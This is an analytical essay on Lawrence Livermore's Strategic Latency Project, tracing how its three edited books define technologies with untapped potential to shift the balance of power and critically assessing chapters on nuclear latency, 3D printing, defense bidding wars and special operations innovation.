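# The Strategic Latency Project at Lawrence Livermore and Its Books on Disruptive Technology

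## What strategic latency means and where the project came from

Strategic latency is a technology's unexploited potential to significantly shift the military or economic balance of power. Civilian nuclear power is the usual example. A country that runs reactors and separates plutonium from the spent fuel has material and skills it could use to make bombs, whether or not it wants them. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California took this idea from the study of nuclear proliferation and applied it to many other technologies, including lasers, robotics, 3D printing, gene editing and artificial intelligence. Their Strategic Latency Project produced edited books in 2014, 2018 and 2021.

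Livermore is one of the US government's nuclear weapons laboratories. It was founded in 1952 and lists nuclear science, lasers, bioscience and high-performance computing among its core competencies (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2025). In 1996 it set up the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) to connect scientists with the people who make national security policy. CGSR does only unclassified work, so outsiders can read what it publishes.

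Zachary Davis, a senior fellow at CGSR who also teaches at the Naval Postgraduate School, has been involved throughout the project. He had edited a 1993 book on why states build nuclear weapons, and in 2006 and 2007 he advised the National Counter Proliferation Center, part of the office that oversees US intelligence. Ronald Lehman is a former director of CGSR. Michael Nacht, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, had been an assistant secretary of defense. Frank Gac and Larry Gershwin came from the National Intelligence Council, which writes the US intelligence agencies' long-range assessments. Gershwin was its national intelligence officer for science and technology, and Gac was a deputy in his office. When the first book came out, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, advertised a talk by Gac on how the intelligence community had prompted the work.

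### From an article to three books

Davis (2011) published first, as sole author, with *Strategic Latency and World Order* in the Winter 2011 issue of the foreign policy journal *Orbis*. Davis asked why powerful ideas so often go unused. Archimedes made his breakthroughs in calculus some 2,000 years before Newton and Leibniz, and Leonardo da Vinci drew a parachute, a tank and a submarine that nobody built for centuries. Davis also asked what signs would show that someone was about to turn such an idea into a weapon.

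The 2014 book, *Strategic Latency and World Power*, was a joint effort with Los Alamos National Laboratory and the National Intelligence Council. Davis, Lehman and Nacht edited it. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Laboratory publishes national security book*, the 139-page book concentrated on 3D printing, lasers and robotics and was the laboratory's first e-book. The editors launched it in Washington on June 10, 2014. The Atlantic Council reported that Christopher Kojm, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, told the audience that power was shifting from traditional military and economic strength toward a country's ability to harness technology. Tai Ming Cheung of the University of California, San Diego, described how China had caught up by acquiring and reverse-engineering foreign technology, and how its government was now paying for basic research and talent.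 Lehman advised diversifying American capabilities, since nobody could say which surprise would come.

On January 8, 2016, as part of the project, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and National Intelligence University, which trains intelligence officers, asked a panel of business experts what analysts who track foreign science could learn from competition in the marketplace. The panel advised watching people, because a fairly small set of driven entrepreneurs, who mostly know one another, pick the technologies that win. The laboratory took this to mean that knowing these entrepreneurs may matter more than deep knowledge of any particular technology. This is plausible, but it is also what business experts would be expected to say, and the panel offered it as a judgment, not a test result.

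Two larger volumes followed. *Strategic Latency* (Davis and Nacht, 2018) divided the subject into Red (adversaries), White (context and theory) and Blue (American use). The 581-page *Strategic Latency Unleashed* (Davis, 2021) applied the idea to special operations forces, the small units that armies train for high-risk or unconventional missions.

### A term that would not hold still

The project's members used "strategic latency" in more than one sense. Besides the books, two short statements define it. Blanken and Davis summed up the project in *Technology Innovation Is Great, But Strategy Is Better*, published in the online journal *The Strategy Bridge* in August 2018. Davis defined the term again in May 2019 at a panel organized and written up by SMA (2019), a Defense Department program that convenes experts for military commands.

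| Date | Source | Strategic latency is... |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2011 | Davis | the condition of a technology that could give military or economic advantage but remains untapped |
| 2014 | The first volume | an inherent potential to shift the military or economic balance of power |
| February 2018 | Davis and Nacht | the "Janus-faced potential" of most technologies to do both good and harm |
| August 2018 | Blanken and Davis | the potential of emerging commercial technologies to shape or disrupt international security |
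| May 2019 | Davis, at the SMA panel | the potential of technology, "new or old", to shift the global balance of power |

In the 2011 sense, latency ends when somebody builds the weapon. The American and Soviet nuclear arsenals were therefore not latent at all, and the thing to explain is why so few others followed. The 2014 wording moved the stress to the size of the effect. Davis and Nacht then lowered the bar a great deal in their 2018 introduction, because they held that most technologies have this two-sided potential. An intelligence analyst who has to decide what to watch gets little help from a category that takes in most technologies. (A few pages on, they do speak of applications that are "strategically significant", so the bar partly returns.)

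Six months later the term covered only emerging commercial technology. Blanken and Davis narrowed it because some observers thought private firms had overtaken the military, which had driven American innovation for most of the country's history. But the narrower meaning excludes Japan's plutonium, which Davis had used as a leading example in 2011, and is hard to reconcile with the 2018 volume, which has a chapter on why nuclear capabilities still matter. By May 2019 the term included older technologies again. The 2014 wording seems the most useful of the five because it sets a threshold and covers both old and new technology, whoever owns it.

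### Dual use, hedging and surprise

Strategic latency is easy to confuse with three related ideas. The first is dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. Governments use this category when deciding which exports to control. A technology can be dual-use however small its effect, so the category includes truck engines, which nobody expects to change the balance of world power.

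A government that hedges deliberately keeps the means to build a weapon close at hand without building it. Davis treats this as an advanced, intentional form of latency. A country can also have latency by accident, simply because it has a large pharmaceutical industry. The two can look identical from the outside, since a satellite photograph of a plutonium plant doesn't reveal the government's motive. This complicates strategic warning, the intelligence work of alerting policymakers to a major threat early enough for them to act.

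Technological surprise depends on what decision makers expected. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), written for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, counts a development as a strategic surprise if it unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. It must also surprise policymakers. The paper's main case is R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 shocked officials in Washington, who had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale, but not most AI researchers, who had seen the papers and patents. In the project's vocabulary, the latency was visible beforehand. American export controls had cut Chinese engineers off from the best chips, and the engineers responded by tailoring their software closely to the hardware they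 had.

Surprise can also come without latency. The Soviet missiles that American officials discovered in Cuba in 1962 were a known type of weapon, but nobody expected Moscow to dare to put them there. Disruption can also be unintended. Langan Riekhof and Lin include asbestos and plastic, which solved the problems people made them for but caused others that forced new regulation. They also concede that whether a surprise counts as strategic is partly discretionary, since it depends on how policymakers react. Analysts cannot know that reaction beforehand, but they can at least look for latency, despite the problems with its definition.

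### The 2011 argument for restraint

Davis defines strategic latency in the *Orbis* article and ends by advising governments to "keep strategic latency as latent as possible for as long as possible". He argues for this mainly from the history of weapons that states could have built but did not.

Scores of countries run nuclear power reactors and even more run research reactors, but he counts only nine that have built nuclear arsenals and kept them. Sweden, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil came close to building weapons but stopped. South Africa, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up weapons they had. Chemical and biological weapons rely on far more common technology, but they have also spread less than one might expect among insecure and aggressive states.

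Some of these examples are weaker than they look. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet weapons and never built their own. A country with a power reactor still needs an enrichment or reprocessing plant to produce bomb material, and few countries have one, so fewer states could build a bomb than have reactors. Sometimes the potential was also never as great as people feared. Blanken and Davis cite C. Wes Spain's work on shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, which analysts wrongly hyped as a game-changer.

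The more serious objection concerns the choice of cases. Davis himself notes that armies quickly adopted rocketry, radar, computers and every mode of transport. With those included, restraint looks peculiar to weapons of mass destruction, and that finding is too narrow to support an argument about technology in general.

Davis infers from the record of restraint that access to technology has not been the main limit. This seems right for industrial states but not for terrorists, an exception he acknowledges under the heading "Intent without Capability". Al Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to make chemical weapons in their own small production units. Aum released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but the sarin was impure and the cult never came near the mass killing it wanted. The inference is also in some tension with his view that export controls have been effective,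 since denying people the goods helps only if access matters. Perhaps the best way to read him is that access matters for those who have already decided to seek weapons, and that most governments never made that decision.

Davis argues that capabilities lie dormant until political forces combine to create the intent to use them. International norms and pressure from powerful states discourage that intent, and insecurity encourages it more than anything else does. Japan, the obvious example, has plutonium, a civilian rocket program and a spotless nonproliferation record. Davis repeats the saying that it is "a few screwdriver turns" from a bomb, though this surely understates the work of designing a warhead that a missile can carry. He thinks Japan may remain without a bomb only as long as it trusts the United States to deter China and Korea with American nuclear weapons.

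That is a sensible reading of Japan, but the theory that explains Japan's restraint by the American guarantee could also have explained a Japanese bomb as a result of insecurity. Davis also says that many of the countries that held back face significant threats, so insecurity alone does not distinguish them from the states that armed. He acknowledges that nobody understands the forces behind restraint well enough to draw conclusions about managing newer technologies.

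A more mundane explanation is that many of these weapons are expensive and do not work very well. Davis lists cost and uncertain military utility among the possible reasons but never separates them from norms. The Soviet Union and the United States both tried to turn mind-altering drugs into incapacitating agents, weapons that would leave an army or a population senseless, and both gave up. Davis offers this as an example of latent power left unused. But when Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-type drug into a Moscow theater in 2002 to overcome Chechen hostage-takers, more than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. A commander who cannot control the dose has a good reason not to use such a weapon, even if no norm forbids it.

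The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits the use of incapacitants in war, because its definition of a toxic chemical includes one that causes temporary incapacitation, and the relevant exemption is for law enforcement. Davis also says that the convention does not ban incapacitants, which is at best half right. The correction supports his case a little, since it means that a norm was at work after all, but not for the Cold War decades, because the convention opened for signature only in 1993.

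Davis is much less comfortable about the present. Private firms now create many of the most dangerous technologies, which governments used to create in secret, and global supply chains carry them past the controls. The network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist, sold nuclear weapons technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran. Chemical makers have learned to produce small batches on demand, and hobbyists can buy computer-controlled machine tools. Small production units are easier to hide, and Davis expects them to bring weapons of mass destruction within reach of individuals.

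The 2018 volume contains a good reply, partly from Davis himself. He and Nacht examined terrorist innovation and concluded that new technology would make terrorists steadily more capable but was unlikely to give them truly strategic effects. The contributors also disagreed about how much was changing. Paul Bracken saw technology narrowing the gap between strong and weak states, while David Chu doubted that it was changing especially fast by longer historical standards. Part of what Davis predicted has since happened, in a different form. Cheap drones have given weaker parties real leverage, while homemade weapons of mass destruction have not played a comparable part. Langan Riekhof and Lin point to the hobby quadcopters that small units in Ukraine use to spot for artillery and drop grenades, and to the Houthi movement in Yemen, whose drone attacks on Red Sea shipping drew allied navies into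 action.

Davis recommends restraint, transparency and norms. Rivals usually fear unused potential less than a finished weapon, so a state that holds back gives them less reason to race. Joint research can help show that everyone is holding back. Norms cannot stop anyone from building a weapon, but they stigmatize its use, and a government then has to decide openly to defy them. His model is the bargain behind the Nonproliferation Treaty, which gave states access to civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build bombs. He thinks any new bargain would need tangible, immediate and lasting rewards.

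Davis recognized that enforcement is the weak point. The 1978 convention against using environmental modification as a weapon has no means of monitoring or enforcement. Rising powers such as India, Brazil and China see the older treaties as favoring the states that wrote them. Davis thought restraint in cyberspace and in orbit was already eroding. Transparency also has limits, because other countries can mistake honest research on defenses against a pathogen for work on a weapon. Latency is not always reassuring either, because a rival that could arm within months leaves its neighbors very little time to respond, which may push them to hedge as well.

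The hardest problem for Davis's argument is that norms and treaties work on governments, but by his own account the capabilities are passing to companies, small groups and individuals. He proposes tough domestic laws to stop them from acquiring or using such weapons, but the police would have to enforce those laws against small production units that he describes as easy to hide.

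## What makes a technology strategic: the 2018 volume

The 2018 volume's broad definition includes fertilizer, which can be used in a bomb, and even nuts and bolts, which can serve as shrapnel. An intelligence agency that applied this definition would have to monitor sales of everyday goods.

In their introduction, Davis and Nacht describe the book as a heuristic, a rough aid to organizing research, and say that none of the contributors claims to have found a unified theory. They also doubt that predictive models can forecast how people will apply technology to their security. Because they let the contributors approach the subject as they chose, the book contains several inconsistent tests of what counts as strategic.

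The Red section covers which countries and groups are acquiring the means to do serious harm, and how intelligence agencies could know in time. The White section is about whether analysts are thinking about the problem in the right way, and the Blue section is about how the US government can get useful technology to its own forces. The contributors include professors, an economist, a futurist, a business executive and staff of the weapons laboratories.

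### Where to set the bar

Joseph Pilat of Los Alamos National Laboratory writes about nuclear latency, meaning how close a country without a nuclear bomb is to building one. The editors, Davis and Nacht, draw the strictest standard for a strategic technology from his chapter, though he doesn't lay out such a test himself. They take from it that few if any current technologies match the nuclear revolution, and that cyberattacks, for example, would therefore not qualify as true strategic weapons.

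Pilat breaks the work of acquiring nuclear weapons into steps. A country first needs enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a weapon, which the International Atomic Energy Agency puts at roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 of uranium. It then needs a working device, perhaps a test, a production line if it wants more than one or two bombs, and a means of delivery. Getting the material usually takes longest. Pilat thinks the most advanced industrial countries, such as Japan, could make a few crude weapons in less than a year. A country with a middling nuclear program would need about five years, and one with hardly any nuclear industry might need more than ten. But he warns against treating these figures as a countdown. Japan would gain little from a handful of crude bombs, and they could put it in more danger from Russia or China before it had the missiles and defenses to go with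 them.

If a technology must match nuclear weapons to count as strategic, almost nothing else qualifies. That test is easy to apply, but it would exclude radar, which clearly mattered to the balance of power in the Second World War.

Daniel Tapia-Jimenez sets the bar much lower. He adapts a 2005 framework by Charles Weiss and counts a technology as strategically latent if it causes at least two of these changes:

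- in relative capability, as when an aircraft becomes stealthier;
- in the means of engagement, such as a drone doing the work of a bomber;
- in the methods of interaction, including who takes part;
- in beliefs, either about facts (whether somebody has tested a bomb) or about what is acceptable (the taboo on using one);
- in the issues that governments negotiate about, as when nuclear weapons gave rise to arms control.

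For most of the chapter, Tapia-Jimenez treats means and methods as a single item, leaving four items on the list. A drone that replaces a bomber and also brings new actors into a conflict could therefore score only once, where it could score twice if means and methods were listed separately.

Tapia-Jimenez's historical example is the submarine-launched ballistic missile. Bombers have to get past air defenses, and a first strike can destroy them on the ground. Submarines are very hard to find, so their missiles could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. This added to American destructive power and also changed how deterrence worked. He thinks technologies with two such effects are harder to counter, which is why he requires two. The submarine-launched missile fits this rule, but a single well-chosen example is weak evidence for a general rule.

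The test is also too easy to pass. Tapia-Jimenez expects nearly any technology of military interest to change capabilities, and he acknowledges that a change in how states interact often implies a change in capabilities, so the same effect can count twice. Even the telephone seems to qualify, since it allowed new kinds of interaction and gave governments something new to coordinate. He sensibly adds that the effects must be meaningful in context, but this leaves the decision to the analyst's judgment, which the test was supposed to help.

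In their own chapter, on terrorism, Davis and Nacht count harm as strategic only if it is enough to shift the balance of power, which excludes a costly but temporary disruption. They find no clear case among 3D printing, miniature chemical reactors, hacking, drones, satellites and virtual currencies. A dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, probably wouldn't qualify either, because the explosion would be likely to hurt more people than the radiation. A true nuclear explosion would qualify, and they reserve judgment on biology. Oil also comes close, since they allow that the Iraqi fields seized by the Islamic State had strategic effects to the extent that the revenue made the group's growth possible.

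This test is hard to apply to attacks whose main consequences come from the victim's response. The September 11 hijackers used ordinary airliners, and Davis and Nacht mention the attacks only to show that terrorists prefer technology they know. The United States then went to war in Afghanistan, and any lasting shift in power probably came more from the American response than from the damage in New York and Washington.

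### The tests applied to 3D printing

Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, builds an object in layers from a digital file. Tapia-Jimenez finds that it improves capabilities and changes how people obtain things. Armies can print spare parts near the front instead of depending on a vulnerable supply line, and engineers can make complex shapes that used to be impractical. A buyer no longer needs a specialized factory, only a printer, the right material and a file, which can be sent across a border over the internet. Printing would therefore weaken export controls, which work best when governments know who the few producers are.

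He concludes that 3D printing is strategically latent on its own merits, but under one of the definitions he gives a few pages earlier, strategic latency is the combined effect of at least two technologies. He expects 3D printing to combine with nanotechnology and biotechnology, so he could have based his conclusion on that.

Comparing printing with nuclear weapons leads to the opposite conclusion. Pilat agrees that printing could reduce the steps, cost and time needed to make weapon parts, and that it could make a secret program harder to detect. But a printer cannot supply plutonium, enriched uranium or other key materials such as maraging steel. Printing would speed up work on a nuclear weapon, but it is not comparable to one. Davis and Nacht are skeptical about terrorists' use of printing for the same reason.

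These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Tapia-Jimenez gives a good reason to monitor 3D printing, and Pilat identifies the main limit on the harm it can do. An official with a fixed budget would probably find Pilat more useful, because he shows what is still worth guarding.

### Bidding against a rival

Leo Blanken, who teaches defense analysis at the Naval Postgraduate School, and Jason Lepore, also a professor, use game theory to examine how competition over new technology affects defense spending.

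Blanken and Lepore's basic model has two countries, one ahead of the other. Each first decides how much of its technology to deploy, then either innovates, which multiplies its own capacity by a fixed factor, or copies what the other has deployed. Suppose the leader's capacity is 10, the follower's is 4 and the factor is 1.5. The follower can reach 6 by innovating. If the leader deploys everything, the follower can reach 10 by copying, but if the leader deploys only 6, copying gets the follower no further than innovating would. By holding back, the leader gives up some strength now to keep a larger lead later. Blanken and Lepore find that faster innovation tends to strengthen the case for doing so.

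They then add a private inventor, who can sell to either government or to private industry. The inventor chooses how much effort, *a*, to make, at a cost of *a*²/2. Each government expects to gain *a* if it buys the invention and to lose *a* if its rival does, so it will bid up to 2*a*, twice what it expects to gain. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Because both governments bid 2*a*, the price is always 2*a*, and the inventor maximizes profit by choosing *a* = 2.

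A government that wins therefore pays 4 for something worth 2. It ends up 2 worse off than if nobody had invented the thing, and so does the loser, whose rival now has it. Private industry outbids them both half the time, so each government loses 1 on average. In another version, the leader gets nothing useful from the invention but buys it anyway to keep it from the rival. Blanken and Lepore compare this to Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp for about $19 billion, which many observers thought was meant to keep the company from other buyers.

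Blanken and Lepore consider two remedies. The first is to persuade inventors to prefer selling at home, and the government gains if they value a foreign dollar at less than half a domestic one. The second is to ban sales to the rival, which gains the government 1/24 on average, a small amount compared with the loss of 1 in the open market. They say that a stronger home preference is always better within the range where the policy helps, but their formula peaks when inventors value a foreign dollar at a quarter of a domestic one. The gain is then 5/96, slightly more than under a ban, because a little foreign demand makes the inventor work harder.

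Blanken and Lepore argue from this that being home to the leading private innovators may harm a country's security. The model supports the narrower and believable claim that fear of a rival can drive a government to overspend on technology. But the home country in the model gets no taxes, jobs or engineers from its technology firms, and inventions don't build on one another. Blanken and Lepore acknowledge that large social benefits, or strong links between inventions, could change the result. Governments also often buy technology without exclusive ownership, in which case paying more does not keep it from anyone.

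### False alarms and real surprises

A government can also overspend because its analysts exaggerate the threat. C. Wes Spain examines two kinds of weapons that experts had long expected to cause mass casualties, shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles and biological agents. According to State Department figures he cites, the missiles had hit 40 civilian aircraft since 1975 and killed more than 800 people. He counts only two successful biological attacks by non-state groups or individuals since the Second World War. A cult in Oregon made 751 people ill with salmonella in 1984, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five.

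Spain blames incentives more than ignorance. An attack that comes without warning counts as an intelligence failure, but analysts can always explain away a warning that doesn't come true. They win promotion by getting reports to senior officials, and a finding that nothing much is happening seldom gets that far. It is also easier to work out what a weapon could do than whether a particular group wants it and could use it. Spain wants analysts to ask whether the group's leaders want mass casualties, whether they can train people, and whether they trust the weapon to work. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, but all ten of its biological attacks failed.

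Spain's explanation is persuasive, but he picked two warnings that mostly did not come true. To show that analysts warn too much, he would also need to count the threats they missed. Elsewhere in the volume, the economist David Chu cites the roadside bomb, a very old idea that gave American forces enormous trouble in Iraq and Afghanistan. Governments may also have prevented some attacks by taking the warnings seriously. Spain partly accepts this, but doubts that it explains the whole gap between warnings and attacks.

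Ron Lehman assumes that some surprises will get through and asks what a country needs to recover from them. His example is Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Experts expected it, and it had no immediate military use. Lehman attributes the shock it caused largely to American mistakes. The government had led the public to expect that the United States would be first, then belittled the Soviet achievement, and then its own rocket blew up on the launch pad. The United States could launch a satellite in January 1958 only because the Army had quietly kept its rocket program alive after officials told it to stop.

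Sputnik is also the best argument for Tapia-Jimenez's low threshold for calling a technology strategic. Anyone who judged technologies against nuclear weapons would have dismissed the satellite because its effects were far smaller, but it changed what people believed about Soviet power and put space weapons on the United Nations' agenda.

Lehman concludes that the government should maintain a broad base of scientists and risky research, so that it has options when a surprise comes. The missile submarine is an example. Engineers took an attack submarine already under construction, cut it in two, and inserted a section with 16 missile tubes. Livermore had developed a smaller warhead that made the missiles practical, and the first boats went on patrol in 1960, about five years sooner than a new design would have allowed.

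A former director of CGSR might be expected to favor more research, though he could still be right. He says less about the danger that a country able to respond quickly can also overreact quickly, which his own figures illustrate. The American stockpile grew from 5,543 nuclear weapons in 1957 to 31,255 in 1967, during a period when many Americans feared a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist.

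### Reading intent from Chinese neuroscience

Celeste Chen, Jacob Andriola and the neuroscientist James Giordano examine a harder case, in which nobody has built a weapon and all the research has a civilian purpose. They argue that China is developing a base in brain science that it could use for military purposes, and that patents and commercial secrecy could hide the change.

Chen, Andriola and Giordano present plenty of evidence of China's capacity. By their count, Chinese neuroscience publications rose from 1,612 in 2007 to 6,664 in 2015. China's military medical universities have their own brain research laboratories, and one studies how the brain functions under military stress. The government can take ownership of inventions it has paid for if state security requires it. In 2016 it created a research agency modeled on DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, to link the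 Chinese Academy of Sciences with the defense ministry.

But the United States also has military medical research, legal rights over inventions made with federal money, and DARPA. A Chinese analyst could use the same reasoning to conclude that Washington was preparing brain weapons. Some of the evidence is also sloppy. The chapter's table of Chinese research includes a study of how neurons in the amygdala encode fear, but the listed source is a laboratory in Bangalore, India.

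Nuclear analysts have an easier job; Pilat advises them to look for facilities that make no sense for a country's civilian energy program, such as unneeded enrichment plants. Neuroscience offers no such clue, because the same study of pain might be useful to both a hospital and a weapons program. Blanken and Davis thought the chapter showed all the signs of a potential shift in the strategic balance. The chapter gives good reasons to think China could develop such weapons, but very little reason to think it has decided to. Spain warns against this kind of threat assessment two chapters later.

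### Whether to copy Silicon Valley

Most of the Blue chapters assume that private companies now lead in technology and that the government has to work with them. To show the scale, Frank Gac and two co-authors roughly estimate research spending as fixed percentages of revenue and national income. This method puts Walmart's research spending in 2013 at about $70 billion, more than the German government's, so the estimates are unreliable. The trend is still real, and Blanken and Davis cite an article reporting that the federal share of American research spending had fallen to a record low.

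The Pentagon had responded by opening the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, or DIUx, an outpost in Silicon Valley, to get closer to commercial technology firms. Toby Redshaw, a business executive who helped overhaul Motorola, doubts that this can do much by itself. He compares Silicon Valley to roulette played with other people's money. Of roughly 100,000 American startups a year, he says, about 4 percent reach a real first round of funding, and they are the ones that can attract investors, not necessarily the ones with the best technology. He argues that taxpayers would not tolerate so many failures, and he wants the government to learn agility from these firms without taking the same risks. He also warns that innovation outposts tend to die once the leaders who set them up lose interest.

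Brian Holmes defends DIUx and similar units as agents of gradual change. He would judge them by their long-term effect on military purchasing, and he values them for helping planners find the right mix of weapons as needs change. Redshaw also wants the institution itself to change, so the two mainly disagree about whether an outpost like DIUx can start the process.

Holmes's standard is fair to a young organization, but it also lets a failing one carry on for years. By August 2018 the Pentagon had dropped "Experimental" from the unit's name, which Blanken and Davis took as a sign that the unit had become a normal part of the department. The change partly answers Redshaw's fear that the outpost would be abandoned, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the Pentagon had started buying weapons differently.

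## The 2021 volume for special operations forces and the response in defense circles

The project's third book narrowed the audience from the Pentagon as a whole to special operations forces (SOF), such as the Army's Special Forces and the Navy SEALs. It has close to 40 chapters by almost 60 writers, according to Friberg's notice on the website SOF News, *Book – "Strategic Latency Unleashed"*. The writers started in 2018 and took two years, and the laboratory put the book online for free in January 2021. Its six parts cover geopolitics, biology, materials, business, the digital world and "multidomain" warfare, which combines operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.

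According to the Center for Global Security Research, the editors paired experts in technology, business, policy and intelligence with experienced special operators, who cowrote the chapters or checked them for accuracy. Blanken and Davis had asked for this kind of mix in 2018 because they thought too much of the debate was speculation about what a technology could do. Operators can catch mistakes about how units work, but they are not the most neutral judges of whether those units deserve a larger role.

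CGSR lists five editors: Davis, Gac, Christopher Rager, Philip Reiner and Jennifer Snow. Nacht, who had coedited the first two books, is not among them. Snow, a lieutenant colonel who had written about 3D printing for the 2018 volume, worked at US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), the headquarters for American special operations and the organization the book was meant to advise.

### Deployed units as a laboratory

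Leo Blanken, who had modeled bidding wars over technology for the 2018 volume, wrote chapter 23 with Philip Swintek, an Army Special Forces officer. In *Special Operations Forces as a Rapid Prototyping Laboratory* (2021), they argue that America's Cold War system for developing military technology no longer works. They want special operations units to try out new equipment and ideas while deployed abroad.

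They compare the Cold War system to a lighthouse. Leaders surveyed the strategic situation, decided what the armed forces needed and directed everyone below them to produce it. This worked, they say, because American planners had one main opponent, the Soviet Union, and understood it well. The planners also knew which technologies would matter, since the Defense Department paid for the basic research. The system's greatest success was the Second Offset, an effort to make up for the larger armies of the Soviet Union and its allies in central Europe. It combined stealth aircraft, better sensors and precision-guided weapons with AirLand Battle, a new doctrine for using them.

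The United States now faces many different threats that it understands poorly, and technology changes faster than it used to. The Defense Department paid for 36 percent of the world's research and development in 1960 but only 3.7 percent in 2016. This decline is the chapter's best evidence for a change of system, though part of it reflects the growth of research in other countries and in private firms.

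Blanken and Swintek's historical claims are less reliable. They say that basic technologies are emerging outside the department's control for the first time in American history, but the telephone, the airplane and the transistor did so earlier. Cold War planners sometimes misunderstood their adversary too, for example by fearing a missile gap with the Soviet Union that did not exist.

The two would replace the lighthouse with a Christmas tree. The star on top would still serve the lighthouse's purpose for needs that everyone agrees on, while the lights around the tree stand for units that innovate on their own. Special operations units would be the first string of lights. They work in every region of the world, their missions vary widely, and the military selects their members for maturity and flexibility.

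Officers studying at military graduate schools would help design and run the trials. Blanken, Swintek and Davis (2020) pointed out in an earlier version of the proposal, *Special Operations as an Innovation Laboratory*, that the government already pays these students. (This Davis is Justin Davis, a Navy commander, not the editor.) They admitted that most of these officers study strategy or social science, not engineering. But they cited Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had told Congress that the Pentagon had plenty of innovations but great trouble adopting them. They also said that not every deployed unit should experiment, because experiments add risks.

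Rapid prototyping means building an early version of something, trying it, and quickly improving it. Blanken and Swintek consider the phrase a buzzword and try to use three research methods to give it a concrete meaning.

A field experiment tests a device in realistic conditions while controlling, as far as possible, for other factors that could affect the result. One complaint is that the military usually applies the term to a demonstration in an empty field on an American base. A deployed unit could instead try the device against a real enemy.

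A natural experiment uses a comparison that circumstances already provide. Their example is a pair of very similar Afghan provinces. American forces operating in both would introduce the innovation in one and use the other for comparison, which costs less than repeated tests in many places. This is not strictly a natural experiment if a commander picks the province, because the choice may depend on something that also affects the outcome, such as friendlier villages. With only two provinces, the arrival of a more capable Taliban commander in one of them could also outweigh the effect of the innovation.

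Inductive reasoning, which soldiers know as "lessons learned", means inferring general rules from particular observations. Blanken and Swintek think the armed forces do this badly, partly because they are conservative and partly because few of their members are trained in it. Induction is the easiest method for a unit in combat to use, but the weakest at showing that a device caused a result.

Testing the device in combat also reveals it to the enemy. In Blanken's own 2018 model, a technological leader had a reason to hold equipment back, but the chapter on prototyping does not discuss this problem.

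### Successes chosen in hindsight

Blanken and Swintek cite several cases to show that special operators already do this work without a plan for it. The US military launched the first Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites in 1978 but had hardly tried the system in combat before the Gulf War of 1991. During the war, special operations teams used it to navigate the desert behind Iraqi lines. Afterward, the Army ordered receivers for all its armored vehicles. In Afghanistan in 2001, teams working with the Northern Alliance, the militias fighting the Taliban, used GPS to map the front lines and direct bombs. In northern Iraq in 2003, commanders used it to follow the scattered teams of the 10th Special Forces Group, Swintek's own unit. Portable satellite radios let small teams in both countries coordinate their attacks with air strikes.

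These cases fit the proposal less well than they first seem to. The Defense Department designed GPS and launched the satellites, so the technology came from the lighthouse, and special operators were early users. Conventional armored units also crossed the Iraqi desert with GPS in 1991, and Blanken and Swintek attribute the later demand partly to the ground and air wars as a whole. They also wrongly describe satellite communication as largely untested in combat before 2001. American commanders relied on it heavily in the Gulf War.

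The counter-drone case is closer to the chapter's ideal. Armed groups in Afghanistan, Syria and elsewhere had begun to attack American troops with drones that anyone can buy, and companies flooded the market with countermeasures they had tested only in controlled conditions. Special operations units tried these devices in the field, ordered more of the ones that worked and avoided the rest. SOCOM and the Army's Asymmetric Warfare Group, which the Army disbanded in 2021, guided the purchases from above. But according to the chapter, the effort had no link to the military's graduate schools.

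The Android Tactical Assault Kit is software for phones and tablets that shows soldiers where everyone is and lets them communicate. In separate graduate school projects, special operations officers adapted it for advising partner forces remotely and connected it to the operations centers that run missions. Some of the officers later used the improved kit in the field. The chapter introduces the kit as an innovation led by students, but Blanken and colleagues had written a year earlier that the Air Force Research Laboratory first developed it. So a government laboratory was again the source, though the students seem to have made the kit more useful.

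The authors chose all of these cases knowing how they had turned out. They mention ineffective and overpriced counter-drone devices without naming any, so a reader cannot tell how often special operators backed the wrong product or rejected a good one. A fairer test would list everything these units tried over about ten years, count what share of it the rest of the military adopted and kept, and compare that with the share for equipment from ordinary trials.

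The cases show that special operators take up new equipment early, but not that graduate students and experimental designs, the new part of the proposal, would improve the results. None of the cases includes a comparison like the one between the two Afghan provinces.

Using elite troops as testers also has a drawback. If special operators are as capable and flexible as Blanken and Swintek say, they may get good results from a device that ordinary infantry would struggle to use. The proposal is still cheap enough to be worth trying, provided that ordinary units repeat the successful trials before the Pentagon buys in bulk.

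### Countering weapons of mass destruction

In chapter 2, *The Role of Special Operations Forces in Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Melley treats technology mostly as a source of danger. He expects better computing, encryption and manufacturing to make secret weapons programs harder to find, and he describes what special operators could do about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. President Obama had already authorized SOCOM in 2016 to take over coordinating the Pentagon's work against such weapons from Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces.

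Melley starts from a Pentagon concept called pathway defeat, which means obstructing a weapons program at every stage from the first idea to delivery. Special operators who know a region and its armed forces may hear about a program early. They can run information campaigns to persuade a government that the weapons are not worth having, and they can sabotage equipment or raid a site. Constant pressure on terrorist groups leaves them less time and money to develop weapons. Melley expects direct action inside Russia or China to be rare because it could start a much larger conflict.

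Melley calls these roles notional and gives no case in which special operators stopped a weapons program. He also suggests adversaries may hesitate to escalate if American forces could destroy their weapons at any moment. But a government that expects to lose its weapons may decide to use them first. Melley himself warns that adversaries who have watched the United States overwhelm its opponents might use such weapons before open fighting begins.

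### From restraint to exploitation

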